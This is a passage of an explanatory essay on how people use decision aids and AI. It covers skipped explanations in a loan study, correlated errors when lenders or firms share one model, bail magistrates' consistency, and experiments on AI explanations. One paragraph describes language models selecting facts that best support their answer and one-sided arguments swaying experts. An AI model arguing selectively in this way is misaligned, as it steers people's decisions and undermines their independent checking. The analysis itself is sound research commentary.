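Rand (2026) describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender influenced the decision. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. This shows that people will avoid examining an AI's reasons, but not that they would examine a less accurate aid more closely.

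The prediction also isn't specific to AI, because a very accurate point score should discourage checking just as much. The hospital alerts even suggest the opposite effect, because false alarms lead people to ignore an aid.

People who check an aid less can still make fewer mistakes if the aid is more accurate. Suppose one aid is wrong in 13 percent of cases and its users catch half of the errors, leaving 6.5 percent of cases wrong. An aid that is wrong in 5 percent of cases does better even if nobody checks it, but one that is wrong in 8 percent does as well only if its users catch about a fifth of its errors. Less checking is most dangerous when the remaining errors are unusually serious or when the aid becomes less accurate without anyone noticing.

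### When everyone uses the same model

Separate decision makers tend to make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one lender may be accepted by another. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants, independently of each other. Only 0.8 percent of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the lenders switch to a shared model that wrongly rejects 10 percent and always follow it, each lender wrongly rejects half as many good applicants, but the share rejected by all three rises to 10 percent.

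Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared model can also harm the organisations using it, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement. In a small example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm, judging independently, ranks the excellent applicant first half the time, second a quarter of the time and third a quarter of the time.

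The firm that chooses first therefore hires her 50 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the other firm has a 62.5 percent chance of preferring her to the remaining applicant, so together they hire her about 81 percent of the time. If both firms instead use a model that ranks her first 60 percent of the time and second 20 percent of the time, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and together they hire her 80 percent of the time.

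Each firm does better by using the model, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the model, a firm hires her 40 percent of the time with the model and 37.5 percent without it. If the rival uses its own judgement, the firm hires her 47.5 percent of the time with the model and about 41 percent without it. However, both firms would do slightly better if neither had the model, since each would then hire her about 41 percent of the time instead of 40.

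How much a shared model increases agreement depends on how much people agree without one. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the magistrates, small decision trees using facts such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85 percent of decisions, after the researchers removed those that no good tree could explain, which were up to a third of a magistrate's cases. The magistrates also refused release on a personal bond 82.5 percent of the time, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also have done well.

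The magistrates seemed to follow different formulas. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The 55 percent probably understates agreement across all cases, because two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree 71 percent of the time. Still, there was plenty of disagreement that a shared aid could reduce.

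In *(De)Noise* (2024), advice from an algorithm made people's decisions more consistent with each other. Their mistakes would also become more alike if they followed the algorithm when it was wrong. A shared traditional aid has the same effect. The federal sentencing guidelines, for example, gave every judge the same harsh rule for crack cocaine. People also follow advice to different degrees, as Virginia's judges did, so some of their errors still differ. The reach of language models may be new, since one model can advise lenders, doctors and analysts at once, whereas a point score usually covers a single kind of decision.

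### Reasons that come with an answer

A checklist also affects how people approach a question, because it tells them which facts to consider. But it lists the same preselected facts for every case. A language model can select different facts each time, including those that best support its answer. In the trial where a coin flip set the agent's preferences, one-sided arguments of this kind swayed experts on most of the choices.

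Simpler explanations have mixed effects. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which facts had influenced its answer. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both of these made them more likely to accept its mistakes. Apart from these two effects, they were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The researchers did not assign trust or responsibility at random, so this account of the causes is less certain than the effect of the explanations.

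One proposed remedy is to give people reasons on both sides and no recommendation. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median, based on 20 facts. Some participants could open lists of the facts for and against, while others saw a recommendation, the evidence, both or neither. The lists did not significantly improve estimates, and people engaged with them only superficially. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues found better decisions with a similar method, but it used only six facts and showed some of the evidence automatically.

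The explanations in both Matschak's and Kornowicz's experiments listed the facts behind a prediction, whereas a language model can also argue a case and answer objections. The experiments may therefore understate a language model's influence. To test whether a language model has more influence than a checklist on what people investigate, researchers could give one group the model's reasons and another a fixed checklist covering the same facts, then record which further facts each group looks up.
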